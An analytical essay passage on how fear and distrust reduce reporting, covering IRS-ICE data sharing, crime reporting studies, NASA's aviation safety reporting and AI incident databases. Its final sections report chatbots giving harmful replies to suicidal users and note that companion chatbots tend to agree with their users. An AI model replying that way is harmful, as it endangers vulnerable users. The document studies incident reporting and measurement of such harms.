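The law behind the assurance had exceptions. Boddupalli explains in *The New ICE-IRS Data Sharing Agreement Has Three Problems* that Congress enacted some of the protections in 1976, after the Nixon administration sought tax records to target its opponents. The same part of the tax code lets the IRS disclose some information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. On April 7, 2025, the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement that relied on this exception. Several senior IRS officials then resigned,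 including the acting commissioner.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people and asked for their addresses. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS processed it. The law requires an agency to supply the taxpayer's address with its request, which makes it hard to use tax records to find someone. But if a name and tax number in ICE's file matched an IRS record, the IRS sent back the last known address without checking the one ICE had supplied. ICE's address entry needed only a five- or nine-digit number where a postal code should be, and some entries read "Unknown Address". About 90% of the 47,289 disclosures came from matches of this kind.

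The law also restricts disclosure to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. A government lawyer told the court that one ICE employee had received all the addresses.

### What the courts have and have not blocked

The first order to stop the sharing came on November 21, 2025, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*. On February 5, 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. According to Brookings, ICE has said it did not use them to deport anyone.

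The federal appeals court in Washington later ruled separately on the agreement and on the procedure that the IRS had used. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to block the agreement, because the law requires the IRS to disclose an address when it receives a valid request. In September the same court upheld the order against the procedure. Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, reports that the judges considered the failure to require a real address the worst of several violations.

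At an October hearing on the government's appeal in the Massachusetts case, the judges repeatedly suggested that the administration's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet.

For now, the IRS cannot use the bulk procedure, but it can still give ICE an address if an official makes a proper request for a particular criminal investigation. Tax records therefore never met the 1971 commission's standard of confidentiality, which included immunity from legal process. Many filers probably believed the law promised them more confidentiality than it did.

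The administration has since proposed asking people to state their citizenship and residency status on the main tax form, according to the Associated Press's *A new Trump proposal would require tax filers to disclose citizenship status* (2026). In the 2019 census test, a citizenship question deterred about 11% of the ITIN households that would otherwise have responded. The effect on tax returns could be smaller, because people who don't file risk penalties and may lose a refund, or larger, because the IRS has already passed data to ICE.

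### What filing counts can show

Brookings reports that about 3.8 million returns for the 2022 tax year included at least one ITIN. There seems to be no official count of such returns filed in 2025 or 2026, and the national total is a poor substitute. The IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026) showed 1.1 million fewer returns (1.3%) than a year earlier on March 27, 2026, but only 341,000 fewer (0.2%) by April 24. Most of the March gap was due to timing, though an analyst who saw only the March figure could easily have blamed fear of ICE.

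Even the smaller gap could be consistent with a serious loss of ITIN returns. If a quarter of ITIN returns had disappeared, the total would have fallen by about 950,000, but 600,000 extra returns from other people would have reduced the gap to the one seen in late April. If all the missing returns had come from ITIN holders and nothing else had changed, ITIN returns would have fallen by about 9%.

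The later IRS figures also show that returns not filed electronically fell from 5.0 million to 3.0 million. The people filing them would include first-time ITIN applicants, who still apply on paper, but also many others. A general move to electronic filing could explain most of the drop.

If ITIN holders stop filing tax returns, the number of active ITINs will be slow to fall, because an ITIN expires only after its holder has not used it on a return for three consecutive tax years. Under the rule as TIGTA describes it, someone who last filed in 2024 would keep an active number until the end of 2027.

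### Tax preparers' accounts

Most of the evidence that immigrants stopped filing comes from the people who prepare their returns. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes*, Solís, an accountant in Maryland, said a few days before the April 2026 deadline that more than 550 regular clients had disappeared, about 15% of the total. The owner of another firm in Maryland and Virginia said that 30% to 40% of clients had not filed. Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* reports that at a nonprofit in New Bedford, Massachusetts, returns from ITIN holders fell by 25% in 2025, to just over 100, and applications for new ITINs fell to 35, a quarter of the previous year's number.

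These are actual counts, but they cover only the customers of particular firms. A missing client may have gone to another preparer, and newspapers are less likely to report on a firm whose business held up. The New Bedford nonprofit is also suing the government over the agreement.

Fear of ICE was not the only reason to stop filing. Solís said that some clients had been deported and others had left, which raises the same difficulty as the dispute over the labour survey. Congress had also restricted the child tax credit. Until 2025, parents without a Social Security number could claim it if their child had one, but now the parents need one too. TIGTA found 3.6 million returns over two years that listed an ITIN and claimed at least one of six credits, including this one. That averages 1.8 million a year, almost half the number of ITIN returns filed for 2022, so many of these filers had money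 at stake.

The dates help separate the explanations. The new rule on the child tax credit first applied to returns filed in 2026, so it cannot explain the fall in New Bedford in 2025. The disclosure of addresses cannot explain it either, because that happened in August, after the April filing deadline. The two agencies signed their agreement only eight days before that deadline, but the nonprofit's waiting list had begun to shrink as soon as Trump returned to office. In 2017, eight years before the agreement, tax services in the San Francisco Bay Area reported about 20% fewer ITIN filers (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2017). If these accounts are typical, many people withdrew before the IRS had broken its promise, because they expected it to do so.

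People who had never filed faced the greatest risk. In *Immigrants and IRS*, Ojeda (2026) reports advice from an immigrant-rights group that filing again reveals nothing new if the government already has a person's current address, but that a first return or a recent move could make a new address available to ICE. This fits the New Bedford figures, in which applications for new ITINs fell three times as steeply as returns. The nonprofit's staff had also explained the risks to applicants, and dozens decided not to go ahead. A data collector that has lost trust may therefore continue to receive information from people it already has on record while fewer new people come forward.

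### The Yale estimate of lost revenue

News reports often quote a tax loss of $147 billion to $479 billion over ten years. The Budget Lab at Yale modelled this range in April 2025, four months before the IRS disclosed any addresses, so it cannot be evidence of how taxpayers reacted to the disclosure. Boddupalli notes that the range depends on assumptions about what taxpayers and employers would do.

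Newspapers were still repeating the range in 2026, sometimes with a different explanation. Boddupalli presents it as the possible cost of the data-sharing agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes the loss to deportations and lower migration as well, and Asenjo Dominguez, in *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Could Cost Up to $479bn in Lost Taxes*, attributes it to the immigration crackdown in general.

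Boddupalli estimates that undocumented immigrants pay about $60 billion a year in federal income and payroll taxes. Without growth, that would be $600 billion over ten years, so the Yale range implies a loss of between about a quarter and four fifths of the total. People who merely stopped filing could not cause a loss that large, because employers withhold much of the tax from wages, and a worker who doesn't claim a refund leaves the government with more money. The larger losses would require many people to leave the country, lose their jobs or move into work paid in cash.

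### Emergency calls in Milwaukee

Police, like overseers of AI, learn about much of the harm they deal with only if someone chooses to report it. In October 2004, off-duty officers in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, and a newspaper made the beating public in February 2005. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016), Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk used an interrupted time series to study how the story affected emergency calls. They modelled the pattern of calls before the story and treated later departures from that pattern as its effect. After controlling for crime and neighbourhood characteristics, they estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls than they otherwise would have. More than half of the missing calls were in Black neighbourhoods.

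*Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob, 2020) disputed this. The result depended on one extreme value in the last week of data, 47 weeks after the story. An extreme value at the end of a series can change the whole fitted curve, including its estimates for the first weeks after the event. When Zoorob ran the same analysis without that week, the story had no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violent crime. Analyses focused on the weeks around the story showed no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole. The raw weekly counts were also stable.

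Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk defended their conclusion in a reply that year, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*. Their original paper had also found fewer calls after other cases of police violence, and a reanalysis of the Jude case alone cannot refute that finding. But a drop of 22,200 calls should be visible without the final week of data, and Zoorob's objection seems strong enough to rule out citing the Jude case as proof that a scandal makes people call the police less.

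Any study of this kind also has trouble distinguishing a drop in reporting from a drop in crime. Controlling for recorded crime is supposed to solve this, but police learn of many crimes through the calls themselves. If people stop calling, recorded crime falls too, so the control can hide part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

### Crime reports in Dallas

Jácome studied the effect of narrower immigration enforcement in *The Effect of Immigration Enforcement on Crime Reporting* (2022). In 2015 the federal government introduced the Priority Enforcement Program, which concentrated immigration enforcement on people convicted of serious crimes. Other immigrants then had less reason to fear that contact with the police would lead to deportation. Police in Dallas, Texas, recorded the ethnicity of each complainant, so Jácome could track reports by Hispanic residents separately. After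 the change, the number of violent and property crimes that Hispanic residents reported rose by about 4%.

Many Hispanic residents of Dallas are citizens, so the people the policy affected probably responded much more strongly than Hispanic residents as a whole. If a quarter of the Hispanic people who reported crimes had feared deportation, and only they changed their behaviour, their reports would have risen by about 16%. The figure of a quarter is only an illustration, since the police did not record immigration status.

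More reports could also mean more crime. Reports by other residents help rule out a general crime wave, but they would not reveal a rise in crimes against Hispanic people specifically. The Dallas result is believable mainly because surveys of victims, which can distinguish more crime from more reporting, support it.

### Telling fewer reports from less crime

The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of Americans whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police found out, so it measures both the amount of crime and the share reported to the police. In recent years, the police have learned of fewer than half of the violent crimes that respondents describe.

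Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst used this survey in their 2024 paper *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety* to study Secure Communities, an earlier federal programme that checked the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested against immigration records. After the programme began, Hispanic victims became about 30% less likely to report a crime, while the rate at which Hispanic people became victims rose by about 16%. The total number of crimes in police records did not change because the rise in crime and the fall in reporting offset each other, so neither change would have been visible from that total alone.

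The programme checked people under arrest, not victims. Victims who stayed silent may have misunderstood this or feared for a relative whom the police could arrest. Either way, a promise that covers only the person reporting the crime may not reassure them.

Comino, Mastrobuoni and Nicolò's *Silence of the Innocents* (2020) used the same survey to study a 1986 amnesty that gave many immigrants legal status. After the amnesty, Hispanic victims in cities with many undocumented residents became considerably more likely to report crimes, while other victims did not. Comino and colleagues estimated that undocumented victims had reported about 11% of crimes, and that this share roughly tripled once they had legal status. These figures are less certain than the direction of the change, because the survey does not record who was undocumented.

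Victim surveys probably understate how much reporting fell, because people too frightened to call the police may also refuse to talk to a government interviewer.

Another method compares crime reports with evidence that depends less on people's willingness to come forward. Police usually learn of a murder whether or not a witness calls, and owners tend to report stolen cars because insurers want a police report. If complaints of assault fall while murders and car thefts hold steady, people may have stopped reporting assaults. The comparison is only suggestive, because assaults may have fallen even though the other crimes did not.

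Ang, Bencsik and colleagues applied the idea more directly in a 2021 paper, *Police Violence Reduces Civilian Cooperation and Engagement with Law Enforcement*. They divided the number of emergency calls in eight American cities by the number of gunshots that microphone networks detected. Gun violence affects both numbers, so if the microphones pick up a constant share of shots, a change in the ratio mostly reflects a change in people's readiness to call. The ratio dropped sharply after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, in both white and nonwhite neighbourhoods, and stayed low for months.

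Microphones can register fireworks as gunfire, and Americans set off unusually many that summer, which would have lowered the ratio even if people were just as willing to report gunfire. But the number of calls also fell, which fireworks would not explain. This is much better evidence than the Jude case that police violence can reduce reporting, although it concerns one of the most widely publicised killings in American history, and smaller scandals may have no measurable effect.

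The evidence on immigration enforcement is stronger because three studies of different policies agree. Hispanic victims reported crimes less often when contact with the police became more dangerous for immigrants, and more often when it became safer. The same is likely to happen with reports about AI if the police or immigration officers can obtain them. Someone who complains that a chatbot gave bad advice about an asylum claim has to reveal that they are seeking asylum, and someone who reports dangerous advice about drugs may have to admit to taking them. If these people don't report, an overseer has few other ways to learn about such harms.

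## Confidential reporting in aviation and medicine

A US pilot who reports a near-accident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may be giving evidence against themselves, because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report instead to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and several writers have proposed it as a model for AI.

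### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Connell, who directed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) until 2018, says in AOPA's *Secret is safe* that the airline had also told the FAA, which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

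The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 and, by Connell's account, received no reports in six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains why pilots held back. Many believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA had also promised immunity to people who reported near misses under a scheme that ran from 1968 to 1971, and then withdrew the promise. Reports fell so far that the FAA abandoned the scheme. This time, the main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports.

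NASA took over from the FAA in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The designers had expected about 2,000 a year but were soon getting more than 5,000. Eisenbraun cites testimony that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. This is hard to reconcile with Connell's figure of zero reports before then, but in both accounts the FAA alone had obtained very few.

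The change nearly isolates the effect of an independent recipient, because the FAA had apparently offered to waive penalties in 1975 too. However, the pilots' and controllers' organisations had also been won over before the 1976 launch, partly by an agreement to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database, and they then recommended the system to their members. Some of the extra reports may be due to that endorsement rather than to NASA's independence.

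### From submission to the returned strip

A reporter fills in a form, online or on paper, with their name and address on an identification strip at the top. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and can alert whoever is able to fix an urgent hazard. They may telephone the reporter for more detail. They then remove everything that could identify the person, return the strip as dated proof of filing, and destroy the original report, so NASA keeps no record of who filed it. By 2018 ASRS had received more than a million reports and, according to the programme, had never exposed anyone's identity.

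Pilots who report have a second protection. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspension, as long as the pilot meets four conditions. The violation must have been unintentional, and it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years, and must have sent NASA a report within 10 days, which the strip proves.

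Confidentiality also has limits. NASA tells people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes such as hijacking and drug running, and forwards any it receives to the relevant agency with the sender's name attached.

The waiver originally protected everyone involved in an incident if any one of them filed a report. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He complained that it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, and that at least one airline had handed out blank forms for pilots to file whenever they might have broken a rule. After almost the whole industry protested, the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who files. Eisenbraun worried that people with something to lose would stop reporting.

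If some did, the totals do not show it. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. This growth overstates any increase in trust, because air traffic has grown, filing has moved online, and NASA now also receives reports electronically from separate safety programmes. The 1979 compromise may itself have added reports, since each crew member now has to file separately to gain protection.

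It is also unclear how many people report mainly for the immunity. Connell calls it a myth that most do, on the grounds that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking, but the other 58% might.

### What report counts say about safety

NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. Because people choose whether to file them, the reports are also not a random sample of incidents, and NASA cautions against using them to infer how common a problem is. The number of reports about a problem is at best a minimum for how often it occurred.

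Reports to ASRS fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. The share sent by air traffic controllers has also fallen, from 44.5% in the late 1970s to 3% in February 2026. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count at least eight other voluntary programmes that the FAA runs for different groups of workers, including controllers. Controllers may be reporting elsewhere, so someone who relied on ASRS alone might conclude that they now make almost no mistakes.

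Reports can also get lost after people file them. In 1981 the FAA fired three quarters of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike. According to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report for Congress, the agency then repeatedly cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database. The FAA later raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. Pilots had been willing to report, but the FAA had lost many of their reports, which made its safety record look better.

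A more recent case shows how a second reporting system can help explain a fall in reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a voluntary reporting programme for business aviation, and its monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that winter weather had raised the earlier figures, that safety had improved, or that fewer employees were taking part. The trade publication AIN (2025) said lower participation could be the more likely explanation, because reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System had stayed high.

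ACSF (2026) now describes its data as useful for showing where risk is concentrated but not for measuring how much risk has changed. Two kinds of event, flying at the wrong altitude and coming too close to other aircraft, have made up about 32% of its reports for three years. A share like this can remain reliable when reporting falls overall, provided that reports of every kind of event fall by the same proportion. They would not if people mostly stopped reporting embarrassing events.

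### The European duty to report

The European Union relies more on mandatory reporting. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation workers must report certain serious events within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which passes the reports to a national authority. They can report anything else through a parallel voluntary system. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional rule-breaking that they learn about only from a report, though national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct.

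The American waiver is more generous in one respect. It still applies if the FAA discovers the mistake some other way, so a pilot who reports can end up better off than one who stays silent. The European rule is mainly meant to ensure that reporting does not make things worse, and it relies on the legal duty to report to obtain the reports. It also lets the aviation regulator itself receive them. A legal duty can work for people who hold licences and have employers, because the authorities know who had to report, but it would be very hard to enforce against members of the public.

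### How few side effects reach regulators

Drug regulators also depend on people to report suspected side effects, and most go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed studies that searched intensively for side effects, for example in hospitals, and then checked how many had reached the voluntary reporting system. Across these studies, the median share that went unreported was 94%.

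The 94% figure is a poor basis for correcting a count, because the middle half of the underreporting estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Each report represents about six reactions if underreporting is 82%, about 17 if it is 94%, and 50 if it is 98%.

Estimates for particular kinds of reaction vary just as widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* collects several from Canada and Australia. The table compares them with a figure Wei and Heim cite for collisions between aircraft and wildlife.

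| Event | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Aircraft collisions with wildlife, United States | 91% |
| Severe skin reactions to drugs, Australia (81 patients) | 72% |
| Severe allergic reactions to drugs other than antimicrobials, Australia (80 patients) | 48% |
| Side effects in general (Hazell and Shakir's median) | 6% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada (674 cases) | 4% |

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, shows that severity alone does not ensure a report. Collisions with wildlife may be reported so well because they are hard to mistake for anything else and more than ten separate systems collect reports of them.

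Fear probably explains only part of the under-reporting in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* describes a survey in which 38% of health workers said they had not always reported reactions they suspected. But among those who had never reported one, 78% said they would have done so if they had noticed any. Some of them must have missed reactions in their patients, and they might still report nothing even if they trusted the regulator completely.

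A review of 21 studies, summarised in The Pharmaceutical Journal, found that the main obstacles to reporting by patients were not knowing that a reporting system existed or being confused about how it worked.

### Publicity, distrust and vaccine reports

Because so few reactions are normally reported to regulators, a small increase in the share of people who report can look like a large rise in harm. If 1,000 people have a reaction and 6% of them report it, the regulator receives 60 reports. If a news story prompts another 6% to report, the regulator receives 120, although nobody else has been harmed. Publicity also leads people to blame a product for illnesses they would have had anyway. Researchers call the resulting increase stimulated reporting.

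COVID-19 vaccines were especially prone to it. Hundreds of millions of doses went out amid constant news coverage, and the US government required vaccinators to report deaths and other serious events whatever the cause. Distrust added to this in some places. Asch and colleagues found that people in more Republican states were more likely to report ill effects, and that the odds of a given report describing a severe event rose by 21% with each 10% increase in the Republican vote. Excluding minor complaints to reduce noise would therefore have made the political difference larger.

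The study compared these reports with reports about flu vaccines, and the association was stronger among older people, according to CIDRAP's *States that lean Republican report more COVID vaccine-related adverse events, study finds*. The study could not establish whether people in Republican states noticed more ill effects or were more willing to report them. Prasad, in *Unhelpful, inflammatory Jama Network Open paper suggests that people in Red states*, called its methods poor and its interpretation biased. The complaint about interpretation has some merit, because if most side effects normally go unreported, the states with more reports may have been closer to the true rate, and the association does not rule this out.

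The study may understate how strongly distrust encourages reporting, because many of the most distrustful people were unvaccinated and so had nothing to report. *Perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine side effects by political affiliation* describes a survey of 1,259 people in which 84% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans had received at least one dose.

Some researchers have begun to use vaccine reports to measure public opinion. *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* examines them for signs that hostility to COVID-19 vaccines was spreading to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. This may be a reasonable use of the data, but the reports reveal less about harm the more closely they follow opinion.

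The vaccine reports are the clearest evidence that distrust doesn't always stop people from reporting. Distrusting the vaccines is different from distrusting the government, which runs the reporting system, but that may not fully explain the reports, since many people who were suspicious of the vaccines were presumably suspicious of the government too. They had little to fear from reporting, because nobody loses a licence or gets deported for reporting a side effect. The government also publishes the reports with the names removed, so critics can use them as evidence against it. People seem to stay silent when they expect a report to be used against them, and distrust leads them to expect this only in some settings.

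### Which features could work for AI

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and rail, to draw lessons for AI. They regard ASRS as the gold standard among voluntary systems but doubt that it would transfer easily to AI.

Having an independent body receive reports does not guarantee that companies will take part. NASA also runs a confidential system for the railways, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. An AI scheme that needed companies to join could fail in the same way, particularly as competing developers are reluctant to share technical information. A scheme that took reports directly from users would avoid this problem, but users would have to know about it. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of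 consumers with a product problem had reported it to the shop or service provider and only 10% to a government agency.

Reports are harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by removing a name, an airport and a few other details, but a chatbot conversation may identify its user in almost every line. Reports about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could expose even more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists what investigators would need after an attack on an agent, including its memory, message history and tool-use records. Experts consulted for the paper warned that such reports could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. Collecting less would protect users, but it might leave investigators unable to work out what happened. ASRS handles a milder version of this conflict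 by keeping the reporter's name just long enough to telephone with questions.

Protecting people from penalties for what they report may be the hardest feature to copy. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The FAA can credibly offer pilots this protection because it is the body that would otherwise punish them. An AI regulator does not control many of the penalties that users fear. Unless legislators give it the power, it cannot promise that the police will ignore a confession of drug use or that an employer will overlook a breach of company rules. Shielding AI companies from the consequences of what they report could also shield them from responsibility for harm. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning from mistakes and for holding companies to account, since few systems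 manage to do both.

Feedback to reporters looks easier to provide. ASRS publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from its reports and has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. When pilots complained of blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert, ASRS issued an alert, and the mirrors' positions were eventually changed. Patients who report side effects often say they want to spare others the same experience, so news that a complaint had led to a repair might encourage AI users to report problems too. The departure of the railway companies that saw no results also suggests that feedback matters. But none of this is experimental evidence that feedback increases reporting.

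The largest difference between AI reporting and reporting in aviation and medicine is who reports. Pilots and doctors have years of training in recognising normal operation. They hold licences, belong to professional bodies that can vouch for a reporting system, and will face the same hazard again at work. Most AI users have none of this. They may not realise that a chatbot's advice was wrong, or may stop using it instead of reporting the problem. Patients are in a similar position, and often do not know that they can report.

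Employees of AI companies are much more like pilots. They understand the systems, and their employers can punish them for speaking up, so a confidential channel run by an outside body might well lead them to report things they would otherwise keep to themselves. But pilots had a union strong enough to refuse to have their reports go to the FAA, and Wei and Heim note that the AI industry has virtually no unions.

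## AI incident databases and reporting laws

No organisation collects reports of AI harm the way NASA collects safety reports from pilots. The main public records of AI incidents come mostly from news stories. The first laws requiring AI developers to report incidents cover few developers and few kinds of harm. Public trust affects what overseers learn from these records and laws, though less directly than it affects a census.

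### How the databases find their cases

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) describes starting work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, because AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes and, unlike airlines, had no shared record of them. The database covers events in which an AI system plays a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether to include it. By mid-2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Most submissions were news articles that a contributor had happened to read, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the submissions, an average of about 40 each.

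The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated the same task. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to search articles from a news-tracking service for incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at about the same time. The software may treat articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart, so a lawsuit can add a second entry months later. It also picks up general articles about trends.

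A loss of public trust would mainly have its effect before articles reach either database, when people who have been harmed decide whether to talk to a journalist or a lawyer. The databases themselves would work much as they do now, because the regular contributors could go on submitting articles and the OECD's software could go on sorting them.

McGregor had expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but says they have not done so in the way the founders hoped. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the two databases with a third and found 9,001 separate incidents between 2016 and September 2026. It looked closely at 1,901 that involved companies with filings at the US securities regulator, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of these.

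### From a harm to a database entry

If someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide and the chatbot does nothing to discourage them, the case must pass five filters before it appears in a public database. Mengesha and colleagues describe these filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and capture. Fear of exposure matters at some of these filters but hardly at all at others.

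Harmful advice from an AI is difficult to detect because nobody else is present when the user receives it. The user may find the reply comforting and see nothing wrong with it, and the company's software may miss it too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were problems in running a commercial service, and harmful advice may well be harder for software to detect.

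Attribution, the second filter, means recognising that an AI system contributed to the harm. A relative may know about a user's crisis but not about the chatbot, and users may blame only themselves. Fear has little to do with either of the first two filters. Distrust of AI probably makes people more likely to attribute harm to it, as distrust of vaccines did with side effects.

Fear begins to matter at the recording stage. A user may delete a conversation so that nobody in the family finds it. Companies also have reasons to avoid keeping records, since McGregor argues that a plaintiff's lawyer would ask a court to obtain any frank written account of how a product hurt someone. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies therefore collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the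 same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor does not measure how many records companies fail to keep, but the companies' position resembles that of pilots before 1976, who risked punishment if they described their own mistakes.

Fear is likely to matter most at the point of disclosure. To report this case, the user would have to tell a stranger about suicidal thoughts, and might worry that an employer or the police would find out. Many people would stay silent for other reasons. They may not know that anyone collects such reports, see no point in sending one, or want to forget the episode. When someone dies, the family may sue, which creates a public record, whereas a conversation without visible consequences leaves none.

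Even after disclosure, a journalist has to decide the case is worth reporting, and a contributor or the OECD's software has to find the report. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers who have the means to publicise them. They contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. Better promises of confidentiality would not help these victims, who may not know that a model scored them.

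The paper's appendix adds a sixth filter, which is whether the case fits the database's definition. A harmful reply that led to nothing worse might count as near harm in the AI Incident Database, but the OECD would probably class it as a hazard, if anything.

The losses at each filter multiply. The proportions in this example are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If each of the first five filters passed half the cases that reached it, only about 3% of all cases would reach the last one. If fear then vanished and everyone who could disclose a case did so, that share would only double to about 6%. Fear may therefore explain only a small part of why the databases miss so many cases. But if growing fear cut disclosure from a half to a quarter, the number of entries would halve, and anyone following the trend would think that AI had become much safer.

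### Suicidal conversations and OpenAI's 0.15%

Mengesha and colleagues' estimates of US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm give some idea of how much the databases miss. The table compares these estimates with the database entries that matched the same definition of harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
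| Individual cases left in the OECD entries after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The rise from 2 to 12 entries exaggerates even the growth in known cases. Both entries for 2024 describe a suicide, but only six of the 12 for 2025 concern individual people. Three others report safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful replies, and the remaining three are general accounts. One of these covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so the company's decision to publish a figure added an entry to the count of harms. An overseer who judged companies by their number of entries would penalise the ones that disclosed most.

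The estimate starts from the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that about 18% were in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the result up to cover other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

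OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to users of all chatbots gives about 51,000 people a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. Adding up the months gives the yearly totals of relevant conversations in the table.

To work out how many went badly, the researchers used OpenAI's tests of successive models. They assumed that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released a new model, and 8% from October, after an update. The harmful share for the whole of 2025 comes to 4 million out of 12 million, or 33%. Dividing 33% by the previous year's 60% gives 0.56, so the rate of harm fell by about 44%. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, though the 0.55 beside it is about right.)

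The 0.15% figure affects the totals but not the rate. If the true figure were 0.3% in both years, the numbers of relevant and harmful conversations would both double, and the rate would still have fallen from 60% to 33%. The fall depends on OpenAI's test results and how quickly the number of users grew.

Both of OpenAI's figures have weaknesses. The company measured the 0.15% in late 2025, but the researchers applied it to every month from January 2024. If users came to trust chatbots more over that time, and so confided in them more, the estimate for 2024 is too high. The figure also counts users rather than conversations, so it misses repeat conversations within a week and counts a conversation that lasts several weeks more than once. The test results come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were challenging. Replies in ordinary conversations were probably better, which would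 make both 2.4 million and 4 million too high.

Applying the figures to other companies is even riskier. ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, and Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, may have done much worse. The researchers estimated about a 10% chance that the harm rate and the number of relevant conversations both rose, allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the estimates of harm.

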